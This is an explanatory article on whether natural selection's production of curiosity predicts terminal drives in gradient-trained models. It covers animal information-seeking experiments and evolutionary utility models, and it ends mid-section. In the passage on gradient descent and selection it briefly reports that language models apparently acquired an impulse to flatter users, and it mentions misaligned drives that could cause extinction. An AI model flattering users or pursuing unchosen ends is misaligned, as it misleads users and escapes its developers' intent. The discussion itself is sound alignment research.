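# Whether evolved curiosity predicts the terminal drives that gradient-trained models acquire

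## The argument from evolved curiosity and the ideas it uses

Curiosity is the tendency to seek information or to approach what is new. People and many other animals show it even when the information is of no use to them, and this is usually explained by natural selection, which favoured traits only for their effect on reproduction. The argument from evolved curiosity is that if such a process gave animals a drive to seek knowledge for its own sake, then training that rewards only a model's score may give the model a similar drive, towards knowledge or some other useful thing. Masanori Hanada's university lecture notes, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), give a short version. They say that evolution "optimised" humans for leaving offspring, yet humans act on objectives of their own, including curiosity, and that a trained model could likewise end up with an objective that agrees with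 the training objective only on the training data.

### How animals and models get their behaviour

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when their bearers leave more surviving offspring. It acts on genes over many generations, without foresight. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, illustrate it with squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ancestral squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived the winter a little more often than the rest, so the urge spread without any of them having to understand winter. A squirrel hides nuts because it wants to hide nuts, which makes hoarding a terminal drive, a disposition to pursue something for its own sake. Someone who fills a cellar in October to have food in January has an instrumental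 goal, which a person pursues only as a means to something else.

Genes do much of this through the brain's reward circuitry, the innate systems that signal which events are good or bad and so steer learning. Sweetness is the standard example. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that selection could far more easily connect taste buds to an existing reward system than connect that system to a concept as complicated as nutrition. The animal then learns for itself where to find sweet things. This is lifetime learning, meaning the changes that experience makes in one animal's brain, which are lost when the animal dies. A cat that has learned to pounce passes on a readiness to learn pouncing, but its kittens still have to learn it themselves.

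Models are produced differently. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, is in effect a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these by gradient descent. They define a loss, which measures how badly the model did on some examples, calculate how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then shift every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Hanada writes the shift as Δθ = −ε ∂J/∂θ, where θ stands for the parameters, J for the loss and ε for a small step size. Training repeats this step a vast number of times.

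A language model normally goes through the procedure in stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text: given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and gradient descent raises the probability of the word that really came next. In reinforcement learning the model produces responses of its own, a reward signal grades them, and training makes the better-graded ones more likely. The mathematics of the two is close. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and R(x,y) for the reward. The gradient of the expected reward is then the average, over the model's own responses, of

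R(x,y) · ∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θ.

Hanada points out that the second factor also appears in text prediction. Reinforcement learning multiplies this factor by the reward, so a response with twice the reward is reinforced twice as strongly. The reward here is a number in a formula, which the model need not perceive or enjoy, whereas an animal's reward circuitry is part of its brain.

### Three things that go by the name of curiosity

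Much of the disagreement about curious machines arises because "curiosity" can mean several things. In the blog post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares distinguishes three. The first is the useful behaviour of noticing a surprise, attending to it, and staying with it until one has an explanation that helps in dealing with the world. The second is an evolved drive, the particular mechanism by which evolution produced that behaviour in humans. The third is something people value for itself, as part of what makes life fun.

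Any AI that achieves difficult things will have to investigate its surroundings, but Soares argues that this implies nothing about what the AI values. He draws a comparison with survival. A competent machine sent to fetch coffee will avoid trucks because it can't deliver the coffee if one hits it. It can reason this way without any fear of death. Similarly, a system might investigate an anomaly because it has estimated that the answer will probably be useful. This leaves open whether such calculation could fully replace curiosity, but the logical point requires only that investigation have more than one possible cause.

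Soares also suspects that the conclusion is false, not just badly supported, but he does not rule out that an AI will develop something vaguely like a human drive. The argument from evolution survives his distinction because it doesn't depend on useful behaviour entailing a drive. It depends on the historical claim that a blind process that has to produce the behaviour tends to arrive at a drive. One commenter on the post argued that a superintelligence could plan its way into exploring, but that if a system has to learn a great deal before it can reason about the value of learning, it may acquire a drive first. Another held that a learner trained to explore optimally might look curious to a naive observer while placing no intrinsic value on information. The two commenters would agree on nearly all of such a system's observable behaviour but disagree about its cause.

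A curiosity drive here means only a terminal drive to get information or encounter new things. Human curiosity includes more. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an impulse to investigate, pleasure in finding out, and a habit of approving of that pleasure, which extends even to fondness for a raccoon searching through a bin. A model could have a curiosity drive without the pleasure and without any opinion about whether having the drive is good.

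### What a look is worth

Distinguishing a curiosity drive from a sensible interest in useful facts requires a measure of how useful a fact is. In decision theory, this measure is called the "value of information", which is how much better one expects to do by choosing after learning something than by choosing before.

Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes. The safe box gives a reward of 5, and the risky box gives 0 or 12 with equal chance. Without looking inside, the agent takes the risky box, because its expected reward is ½ × 0 + ½ × 12 = 6. If the agent can look inside the risky box first, it takes that box when it sees 12 and the safe box when it sees 0, so its expected reward rises to ½ × 12 + ½ × 5 = 8.5. Looking is therefore worth 8.5 − 6 = 2.5, and an agent that cares only about its average reward should be willing to give up as much as 2.5 to look.

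In general, if a stands for the choices still open, s for the facts that the look would reveal, and u(a,s) for the payoff,

value of information = E[maxₐ u(a,s)] − maxₐ E[u(a,s)].

The first term is the average payoff if the agent chooses after learning the facts, and the second is the best average payoff it can get by choosing without them. The difference is never negative, and it is zero whenever nothing the agent could learn would change its choice. If the risky box paid 6 or 12, for example, the agent would take it whatever the look revealed and would expect 9 with or without looking, so the look would be worth zero even though it would resolve the agent's uncertainty. In the original set-up, the look is worth 2.5 before the agent commits to a box and zero afterward, because only one option remains and the two terms are equal. The look then provides non-instrumental information, meaning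 information that cannot change any choice still open to the one who gets it.

The choices "still open" include future ones. If the agent will meet the same boxes again, looking in the locked one may teach it something it can use later. Psychologists often use a looser standard. *Metacognition of curiosity* counts information as non-instrumental if it does not lead directly to immediate tangible benefits such as money or food, and the review *Boredom and curiosity* does so if the information has no bearing on a reward currently at stake. An animal that wanders through a wood in June and remembers in December where the hazels are was seeking non-instrumental information by either of these standards, but not by the strict definition. Much of what is taken for pure curiosity in the wild may be of this kind.

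The usual test for a curiosity drive offers a subject information that has no practical use and observes whether the subject will give up anything, however small, to get it. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) describes an experiment in which subjects named a price for information about their own preferences. In one part, they had a 0% chance of getting into the school, so the information could make no difference, but about 17% still offered money. These subjects also tended to pay more for information in another part of the experiment, and their offers were further from what theory recommends. *Real or bogus*, which looked for traits that predict who falls for phishing emails, found that 55% of subjects were willing to pay to learn which lottery had determined their payoff. The difference between these rates suggests that willingness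 to pay depends a good deal on what the information is about and how the experimenter offers it. Researchers also run versions of the test in which an animal gives up part of a reward for information.

Passing the test is weaker evidence of a desire for information than it seems, because habit can produce the same behavior. An agent might have met the two boxes a thousand times, always giving up little to look and nearly always with its choice still open. It may well have learned the rule "look first" without the condition "if the choice is still open", since the condition would hardly ever have changed what it did. When the experimenter locks the choice, the agent follows the rule anyway and gives something up to look. It is then applying a good policy in a case the policy does not fit, which does not show that it wants the information.

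Longer observation can help to distinguish a learned habit of seeking information from a real drive for it. A habit learned from rewards should fade, even if slowly, when looking repeatedly requires a sacrifice and brings no reward. An agent with only the habit also has no reason to search for another way to get the information when someone blocks the usual one. With a real drive, the information itself keeps the behaviour going. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a habit that never faded and kept finding new outlets would in practice be a drive. Subjects may also give things up for something other than information. *Curiosity or savouring?* found that people's information seeking depends on whether the news is good or bad as well as on how uncertain they are, so they may partly be seeking the pleasure of looking forward to a win.

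### Four premises and two conclusions

With these terms in hand, the argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection gave animals a general curiosity drive.
2. It did so because information helped animals to reproduce.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the ways that matter.
4. Information also raises a model's score in training.

The argument requires that animals have a curiosity drive, that the drive be general, and that it come from selection. It must be general because an urge to find food would tell us little about a drive for knowledge as such. *Metacognition of curiosity* leaves open where the drive comes from. The desire for non-instrumental information may have evolved, or each individual may acquire it during development because information so often turns out to be useful. If individuals acquire it, selection produced a capable learner, which then developed the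 drive, and the natural comparison for training a model would be an animal's life rather than the history of its species.

The premise about reproduction supplies the reason for the drive and is clearly plausible. Information can bring food, safety and relationships, as Scientific American's *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning* notes, and the urge to learn persists even when no benefit is in sight. Yudkowsky and Soares connect these facts in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* by suggesting that knowledge sometimes proves valuable in ways nobody could have foreseen, so creatures that delight in learning pick up things that creatures attending only to visible benefits would miss. But curiosity might instead be a by-product of some other feature of brains, such as a strong response to surprise, and then its existence would give no reason to expect a drive wherever information is useful.

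Most of the dispute concerns the resemblance between gradient descent and natural selection. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that both processes keep whatever works. Gradient descent favours the mechanisms that most easily produce immediate improvements in score, even when that builds an unintended drive into the model. Yudkowsky and Soares give flattery as an example. Training often reinforced language models for pleasing their users, and the models seem to have acquired something like a basic impulse to flatter, where the developers had hoped for a wish to help. A speaker in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue on AI risk, accepts that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences change the lesson. Others think the differences matter. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), uses an evolutionary analogy himself but warns that evolution selects genomes,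 which build brains that then learn values, rather than selecting the values directly. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing training to breeding instead of natural selection. Which differences matter depends on what one wants to infer. The fact that both processes keep what works may be enough to predict unintended drives of some sort. To predict curiosity in particular, one would also want training to share the conditions that made a drive for information useful to animals.

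Whether seeking information improves a model's score depends on the stage of training. During pretraining, the developers choose the text and the model cannot look for more, so seeking cannot improve its score, even if the information itself does. Seeking is more likely to help during reinforcement learning. A model that reads the relevant files before it changes a program will often do better than one that guesses, and the reward then strengthens the habit of reading them. A commenter on Soares's post argued that curiosity is useful, and so emerges, only when all of several conditions are met: surroundings unpredictable enough to be worth exploring but not so chaotic that nothing learned stays true, the ability to act on what one learns, a life long enough for the learning to repay the effort, and a memory.

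Writers on both sides shift between two conclusions. The narrow one is that models will want information for its own sake, and the wide one is that they will want some useful means for its own sake. The narrow conclusion implies the wide one because information is a useful means, but the wide one could be true without the narrow one, for example if a model came to value approval or tidy code and remained indifferent to knowledge. The wide conclusion also needs less support, since hoarding and the taste for sugar illustrate it as well as curiosity does, and it could be true even if animals have no general curiosity drive. However, it is hard to test because it leaves open which means models will want.

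Yudkowsky and Soares accept the wide conclusion but doubt the narrow one. They expect a superintelligence to seek information instrumentally. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, they allow that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop information-seeking instincts. However, they would not expect those instincts to look much like human curiosity.

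Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, bases his hope on the outcome that the narrow conclusion predicts. He said in remarks that Fortune (2023) reported, and again in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that a maximally curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are more interesting than lifeless planets. The wide conclusion alarms Yudkowsky and Soares, because a powerful model whose training had turned useful means into ends would pursue things nobody chose and could cause human extinction as a side effect.

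## Evidence that animals have a built-in drive for information

Experimenters have repeatedly shown that animals choose information they cannot use, and some give up food or water to get it. It is harder to show that animals are born with this preference, or that it extends to information in general. The premise about natural selection requires both claims to be true.

### Paying for useless news

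In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) trained two rhesus macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds after either choice, the monkey received a big or a small drink of water with equal probability. One colour brought up a symbol whose shape showed which drink was coming, while the other brought up a symbol that gave no information about the drink. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

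The experimenters added a later symbol that always revealed the size of the drink well before it arrived, so that the monkey's choice affected only how early it found out. They did this because a monkey that knows what is coming might enjoy the drink more, for instance by tensing its cheeks in time. Both monkeys still chose to find out at once, and when the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices to match. Neither monkey had to give up any water to find out early, however, so the experiment did not measure how much water they would have given up.

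In 2015, Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin measured how much water monkeys would give up to learn the result of a gamble early. The monkeys chose between gambles on a screen, where coloured columns showed how much water they could win from each. One gamble revealed its result immediately and the other made the monkey wait. According to the University of Rochester, where Blanchard and Hayden worked, the monkeys accepted winnings up to 25% smaller to find out early. Their preference for finding out early was stronger when the stakes were higher.

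Mice will also give up some water to learn sooner whether water is coming. In *Representations of the intrinsic value of information in mouse orbitofrontal cortex*, Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023) gave thirsty mice a choice of two ports, each of which delivered water on 25% of visits after a ten-second wait. At one port, a smell at the start of the wait indicated whether water would come, while the smells at the other port were uninformative. The mice chose the informative port on 78% of free choices. Thau (2026) reports in *Wouldn’t you like to know?* that they kept preferring it as long as it gave no more than 4 to 6 microlitres less water than the other.

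Mice left the informative port when an odor signaled a bad outcome, so they might have chosen that port because they could leave it early. To test this, Bussell and colleagues built a version of the task in which both ports gave a signal two seconds before the outcome. Mice now left both ports during the wait and returned more readily the more they expected water, but they still chose the informative port 81% of the time.

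Starlings have given up far more for information. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), six starlings chose between two keys. One key gave food on 50% of choices but left the bird in doubt for ten seconds. The other gave food on only 20%, but it immediately changed to a colour that revealed whether food would follow. The birds chose the informative key 99.9% of the time, and so got 60% less food than they could have.

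They chose it just as firmly when the experimenters cut its chance of food to 10%. At 5% they still chose it about 75% of the time on average, but the birds varied so much that this did not differ significantly from chance. At 0% they abandoned it. When the experimenters offered the colours directly, the birds preferred the one that meant certain food to those that meant a 50% chance, and preferred those to the one that meant no food, so confusion about the colours does not explain their choices.

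### Could animals learn the preference from food?

An animal might like information only because information has often come before food. Clark Hull's once-influential drive theory traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. Whatever regularly precedes the satisfaction of a need becomes rewarding too, a process called secondary reinforcement. If exploration is rewarding only for this reason, each animal acquires curiosity during its own life.

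Observations of exploring animals made this hard to believe. In 1950 Harry Harlow argued that rhesus monkeys have a drive to manipulate things, because they worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount similar findings in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*: under certain conditions hungry rats explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, rats cross electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys press a bar to look out of a window.

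None of this refutes Hull directly, since exploring could have led to food earlier in these animals' lives. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne thought such an origin increasingly unlikely, partly because exploration appears so soon after birth. Singh and colleagues explain that young children have had little opportunity to learn that exploring brings food. In addition, a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the original reward still follows it at least occasionally, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without that reward. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence favours a motivation that evolution built in.

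These are good reasons to think that exploration is built in, but they do not apply to the experiments with symbols and smells. According to a review by Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), *To know or not to know?*, almost nothing is known about how the preference for advance notice develops over an animal's life. The mice in Bussell's experiment had five to eight weeks of training. The symbol for a big drink always came before a big drink, so the preference could not have faded for lack of reward.

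A more modest explanation based on learning could therefore still account for animals' preference for advance notice. The symbol for good news becomes pleasant because food or water follows it. The symbol for bad news should become unpleasant, but if it affects the animal less, the animal will prefer the informative option. It would then be choosing a chance to see a pleasant symbol, and it need not care about information at all. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledged that their experiment could not rule this out.

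The evidence differs between species. According to the review, pigeons show no interest in signals that clearly announce only bad outcomes, although bad news removes uncertainty just as well as good news does. This favours the learning account. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a group of starlings for which the informative key went dark, instead of showing a colour, when food was coming. These birds avoided that key at first, but by the end they chose it 97.7% of the time. The preference evidently does not require a bright signal for food, though the dark key may itself have become a signal of good news.

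Goldfish learn by association, as birds and mammals do, so if such learning were enough to produce the preference for advance information, goldfish should have it too. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave eight goldfish more than 500 choices each between two sites that delivered food equally often. One site signalled the outcome five seconds ahead. The fish developed no preference for that site, although they had learned something about the signals, since they stayed by the dispenser when food was coming and swam away when it was not.

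This counts against the learning account, but only moderately. When the fish could choose between signals, they showed no preference for certain food over a 50% chance, so the good-news signal may never have become especially attractive to them. The bad-news signal clearly repelled them. If the good-news signal was only weakly attractive, the learning account would not predict a preference for the informative site. The wait may also have been too short, since mice cared less about advance notice when Bussell and colleagues shortened their wait.

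### Circuits for novelty and for news

A built-in drive for information would be more plausible if the brain had dedicated machinery for handling information. The best candidate is the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain. In *Neuronal mechanisms of novelty seeking*, Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2021) showed four monkeys familiar patterns on a screen. When a monkey looked at a pattern, a picture replaced it. Some patterns led to a picture the monkey had never seen, and others led to a familiar one. The juice reward was always the same. All four monkeys looked sooner at the patterns that led to new pictures.

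Many neurons in the zona incerta became active before these glances. Weak electrical stimulation of the region made gaze shifts easier, and when the researchers inactivated it, the monkeys sought novelty less. Dopamine neurons, which respond to unexpected rewards and help the brain learn from them, reacted strongly to unexpected juice but hardly at all to the prospect of a new picture. The prediction of novelty seemed to come instead from a part of the temporal cortex involved in seeing and remembering objects.

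Mehran Ahmadlou, Alexander Heimel and colleagues found a related circuit in mice. Their paper *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior* (2021) identifies inhibitory neurons in the middle part of the zona incerta that a mouse needs in order to decide to investigate an object or another mouse. According to Ajuwon's review, stimulating the circuit could make mice prefer new objects to food. The review *Seeking motivation and reward* adds that raising or lowering the circuit's activity changed how much thorough investigation the mice did but did not affect more cursory investigation.

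*Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* describes recordings in which zona incerta neurons responded whenever mice moved, whether they were exploring or working towards a goal, so it would be too simple to call the region a curiosity centre. Movement alone does not easily explain the monkey results, because the monkeys moved their eyes to both kinds of pattern and the neurons still responded differently to each. Novelty seeking is also not completely separate from dopamine, since *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline* links a loss of novelty seeking in ageing mice to weaker activity in dopamine neurons. Ogasawara's finding may hold only where novelty is unrelated to reward, a condition the experiment was designed to ensure.

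Advance notice seems to work differently from novelty. Ogasawara and colleagues also gave monkeys an advance-notice task, and it did not produce the pattern of zona incerta activity that novelty did. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 presumed dopamine neurons and found that the same cells signalled the expectation of both water and information. The response to information was stronger in the monkey that preferred it more. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations* later found that the lateral habenula, an ancient structure that restrains dopamine neurons, combines the value of information with the value of other rewards and influences the animal's choice.

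The brain appears to represent the value of information separately from the value of water before combining them. Bussell and colleagues recorded 1,138 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice, a region involved in decisions, and about a fifth responded differently to smells that signaled information was coming. The pattern for information was distinct from the pattern for water, though some neurons took part in both. The information pattern emerged as the mice learned the task, so it cannot show that they were born valuing information. The study was published in *Nature Neuroscience* in July 2026, and the Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* still describes the origin of the preference as an open question. Evolution may have made information valuable in itself, but mice may also dislike uncertainty or enjoy looking forward to a drink.

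### The choice in its natural setting

Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that the starlings' choice reveals a defect in the birds' reasoning. Outside the laboratory, a bird that learns it will get nothing can leave. Suppose a predator can chase either of two kinds of prey, and a chase lasts ten seconds. One kind escapes half the time and gives no early sign of whether it will, so the predator spends an average of twenty seconds chasing per catch. The other kind escapes more often but shows at once whether it will get away. The predator can give up the hopeless chases immediately and spend only ten seconds chasing per catch, however rare the catches are.

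The starlings in the experiment could not abandon a wait, even when food was certain not to come. Only 20% of their choices led to food, so with these hopeless waits included, they waited an average of fifty seconds per meal. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that birds do not count the time spent in hopeless waits. Natural selection would not have favored counting it, because birds in the wild would leave instead of waiting.

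The proposal predicts that the informative key should lose its appeal if the news comes only at the end of the wait, because there is then no waiting left to ignore after bad news. The experimenters tested this with another group of starlings by delaying the news for ten seconds, and those birds chose the 50% key almost every time. A dislike of long uncertainty would predict the same result, so the test is consistent with the foraging account but doesn't favor it over that explanation.

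The arithmetic also omits the time a predator needs to find its next prey. Suppose each search takes 25 seconds, the interval between trials in the experiment. A predator that drops every hopeless chase then needs 135 seconds per catch of the 20% prey (five searches and one chase), but only 70 seconds per catch of the 50% prey (two searches and two chases). The informative 20% prey would be the better choice only if a search took less than about 3.3 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that birds ignore search time when they compare two options because it is common to both, and that in the wild they mostly meet prey one at a time. Starlings may well choose this way, but then usable information would not make their most extreme choices profitable in every natural setting. The foraging account much more easily explains a preference for the informative one of two equally rich sources.

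Even where the account succeeds, it weakens the starlings as evidence of a curiosity drive. A bird that ignores the time it spends waiting after a signal that no food is coming sees the informative key as a source of quick food, and need not value the information itself. The animals that give up the most food for information may therefore be among those that want it least. According to Ajuwon's review, rats, unlike starlings, stop choosing the informative option when it means giving up a lot of food. The original foraging model could not explain this difference.

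### One drive or several

Most of these experiments test a narrow kind of information. According to the review, the animals usually learn about the size or timing of a food or water reward less than fifteen seconds away. An animal with general curiosity should also want to know about other animals, the layout of its surroundings, and what would have happened if it had chosen differently. The best evidence for anything like human curiosity comes mainly from one species, the rhesus macaque.

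Other work widens the range of what animals seek, but it also makes a single drive less likely. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques an unrewarded touchscreen game similar to hide-and-seek. Two buttons made puppets appear, and the buttons differed in how predictable the puppets' locations were. When the monkeys could perceive the difference, they shifted towards the button with intermediate uncertainty. These monkeys kept creating uncertainty, whereas monkeys that choose to learn early about a drink are removing it as soon as they can.

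A desire to learn as much as possible could explain why animals prefer moderately uncertain events, but it doesn't explain their preference for advance notice well. Moderately uncertain events are good material for learning, and Ajuwon's review describes evidence that human infants look longest at sequences from which they are learning fastest. But after thousands of trials, a monkey has nothing left to learn about what the symbols mean, and it still wants to see them. Mammals also don't always welcome novelty. *The zona incerta in control of novelty seeking and investigation across species* (Monosov, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2022) describes an adaptive tendency to seek or avoid new objects depending on the context, even before the animal has learned whether they are good or bad.

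Separate circuits would not by themselves rule out general curiosity, since a brain could use several mechanisms to cover everything worth knowing. But the known preferences don't cover everything. Pigeons pass up purely bad news, and goldfish were indifferent to advance notice. Nobody has tested any invertebrate on the tasks in Ajuwon's review. The experiments support a collection of preferences for particular things that often accompany useful information, such as a new object or a signal that resolves uncertainty.

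The argument from evolved curiosity can therefore assume that natural selection gave at least some mammals a built-in motivation to explore and look at new things, even if they have not previously found food that way. It can also assume that several mammals and birds will give something up to get advance notice, but not that they are born wanting it or want it for its own sake. Assuming a general drive for knowledge would go beyond the evidence. On the narrower assumptions, evolution is a precedent for drives towards particular signs of useful information. A model that resembled animals in this respect might, for example, seek out novelty whether or not it learned anything.

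## Why selection would reward information for its own sake

Information helped animals to reproduce, but that does not explain why they should want it for its own sake. An animal that wanted only offspring, and understood how information leads to them, would seek information whenever that helped and would never give up food for useless information. It ought to leave more descendants than a curious animal. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this puzzle separately, and in both sets of models a drive becomes worth having when the animal makes mistakes that selection cannot correct directly.

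### A utility for the act itself

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) reduces the problem to an agent's choice to accept or reject a single option. The paper's examples are mostly about eating, but the option could also be to inspect an unfamiliar patch of woodland. The agent succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects, where success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The true benefit of accepting is therefore Δ = p − q. The agent knows neither probability, but it receives a noisy signal of each and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. It then subtracts its estimate of q from its estimate of p to get δ, the perceived benefit of accepting.

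Success gives the agent a utility of 1 and failure gives it 0. Selection can also attach a utility y to the act of accepting, which the agent gets whether it then succeeds or fails. An agent that maximises its expected utility will

accept if y + δ > 0.

If y is zero, the agent inspects the patch only as a means to success. If y is positive, the agent also values inspection regardless of the outcome, so a positive y is a very simple terminal drive.

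Selection favours the y that makes success most likely. To find it, consider the occasions on which the agent is exactly indifferent, so that δ = −y, and average the true benefit over them. If the average is positive, the agent is turning down some options that would have helped, and a slightly higher y would serve it better. If the average is negative, a slightly lower y would. No small change can improve matters once

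E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0,

which means that the true benefit averages zero whenever the agent's estimate equals −y. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the true benefit never falls, on average, as the estimate rises. Small mutations in the right direction are then enough to reach the best value.

Setting y = 0 is therefore best only if the true benefit averages zero when the agent estimates it at zero. An agent that processes its signals perfectly meets this condition, so a drive could only cause it to make mistakes. An imperfect agent meets it only by coincidence, because its errors would have to cancel out at exactly the point of indifference. Some utility on the act therefore "generically" helps an imperfect agent, meaning that it helps in all but a negligible set of cases.

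Suppose an agent always underrates inspecting an unfamiliar patch by 0.1. If inspection would raise its chance of success by 0.06, the agent estimates −0.04 and walks past. Adding y = 0.1 to the estimate gives 0.06, so it inspects. If inspection would lower its chance by 0.03, the agent estimates −0.13. Adding y = 0.1 gives −0.03, so it rightly moves on, but adding y = 0.2 would give 0.07, and it would inspect and be worse off. The best y is 0.1, which exactly offsets the error.

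The same drive would make the agent give up some chance of success for useless information. Suppose it correctly sees that looking cannot change anything and will lower its chance of success by 0.05. Then y + δ = 0.1 − 0.05, which is positive, so it looks anyway, as it would for any loss below 0.1. This waste would persist under selection if such cases were rare, or if selection could not attach a different utility to them. The mice that gave up a few microlitres of water for early news behaved as such an agent would.

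The best y depends on the agent's error when it is close to indifferent, which may differ from its average error. Suppose the true benefit averages 0.1 + 0.5δ when the agent's estimate is δ, and the estimates average 0.4. The true benefit then averages 0.3, so the agent overrates inspection on average. But the true benefit falls to zero when the estimate is −0.2, so the best y is 0.2, and selection should push this agent to inspect even more. In general, if the true benefit averages a + bδ, the best y is a/b, which grows as the estimates become less informative. Samuelson and Swinkels offer blinking as an extreme example. People can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, presumably because they seldom have reliable evidence that not blinking is a good idea.

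In the model, y need not be positive. An agent that overrates inspection when it is close to indifferent would do better if it disliked inspecting. A curiosity drive follows from the model only if we also assume that animals tend to underrate information.

Samuelson and Swinkels's account of fear suggests why selection might reward information for its own sake. Someone who wrongly thinks a swamp is free of deadly snakes usually notices nothing wrong until a bite kills them, whereas someone who wrongly trusts a poisonous mushroom usually falls ill and learns from it. A built-in fear is therefore more useful against snakes, even if the mushrooms kill more often per encounter. Similarly, an animal that overrates unexplored patches learns its mistake by inspecting a few, while one that underrates them walks past and never discovers what it missed. Because experience corrects too much curiosity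 more readily than too little, selection is more likely to favour a built-in push to explore. Where exploring can be fatal, the same reasoning favours caution, which fits the finding that mammals seek or avoid new objects depending on the context.

### Why the animal cannot simply know better

Selection could instead have corrected the agent's estimates, making a drive unnecessary. But Samuelson and Swinkels argue, as Yudkowsky and Soares do about sweetness, that a liking is much easier to evolve than the knowledge behind it. Mutation would have to search a far larger space of possible brains to build in knowledge of vitamin A than to adjust a liking for carrots. The model depends only on this difference in difficulty, not on how much a genome can specify.

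A better general rule for interpreting signals wouldn't remove the need for the drive either. In one of the paper's examples, the agent perfectly observes the chance that accepting will succeed, but its signal about rejecting is pure noise. The true chance that rejecting will succeed is always one third. If the agent takes both signals at face value, its best y is also one third. Some other rule would make y = 0 best, but only for one particular value of the chance from rejecting. An agent that uses one rule in many situations will therefore need a utility on the act in nearly all of them.

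An animal has too few offspring to learn reliably from its own life which choices lead to more of them, as Robson (2001) points out in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate this with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. An individual tries each once and commits to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie. A beats B with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and they tie with probability 4/9, so the individual chooses A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and the worse option, B, with probability 1/3.

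After the trial, such individuals average 14/9 offspring, or about 1.56. Individuals born with a preference for A average 5/3, or about 1.67, and come to dominate the population. The inborn preference in effect replaces one animal's experience with that of many ancestors. Robson compares it to the chess program Deep Blue's score for each piece. The program could not search to the end of the game, so its scores were based on how much such pieces had generally contributed to winning.

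This argument explains a taste for food better than it explains curiosity. Food arrives often enough for an animal to learn from it, and an animal that already wants food might learn when exploring is worthwhile. Robson describes a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food in the short run to learn which source was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum. A drive for information adds more when the benefits of exploring come so late, or so irregularly, that an animal learns too little about them even from regular meals.

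### Searching for the best reward

Singh and colleagues studied the problem by simulating agents that learn from reward. They keep two measures apart: the fitness by which the experimenter judges an agent's whole life, and the reward from which the agent learns during it. The agent tries to maximise only the reward. The optimal reward function is the one that gives this particular agent the highest expected fitness:

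r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)].

Here r is a candidate reward function, h is the history of everything that happens to the agent when it learns with r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The expectation averages over the environments the agent might be born into and over chance events in its life, and "arg max" picks the r with the highest average. The candidates include a reward for fitness itself, so by definition the optimal reward function can't do worse than that one. It was an open question whether another reward could do better.

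A terminal drive towards a useful means can increase fitness even when it has nothing to do with information. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed this with a simple case in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* Their agent gained fitness only by eating, but it could not eat while it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and all those that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalised thirst, although water added nothing to fitness. When the penalty was too large, the agent drank more than it needed to and ate less.

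In 2010 they ran experiments on intrinsic reward, which is reward for acts, such as exploring, that serve the final objective only indirectly. They found no sharp boundary between intrinsic reward and other reward. Even sex only predicts reproductive success, though more closely than play does.

In the first experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. It had to find a box, open it and eat at once, because the food escaped one step later. In the harder version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.05 for an ordinary hungry step, and −0.01 for a hungry step with a box half open. A hungry agent was therefore penalized least when it opened a box, even an empty one.

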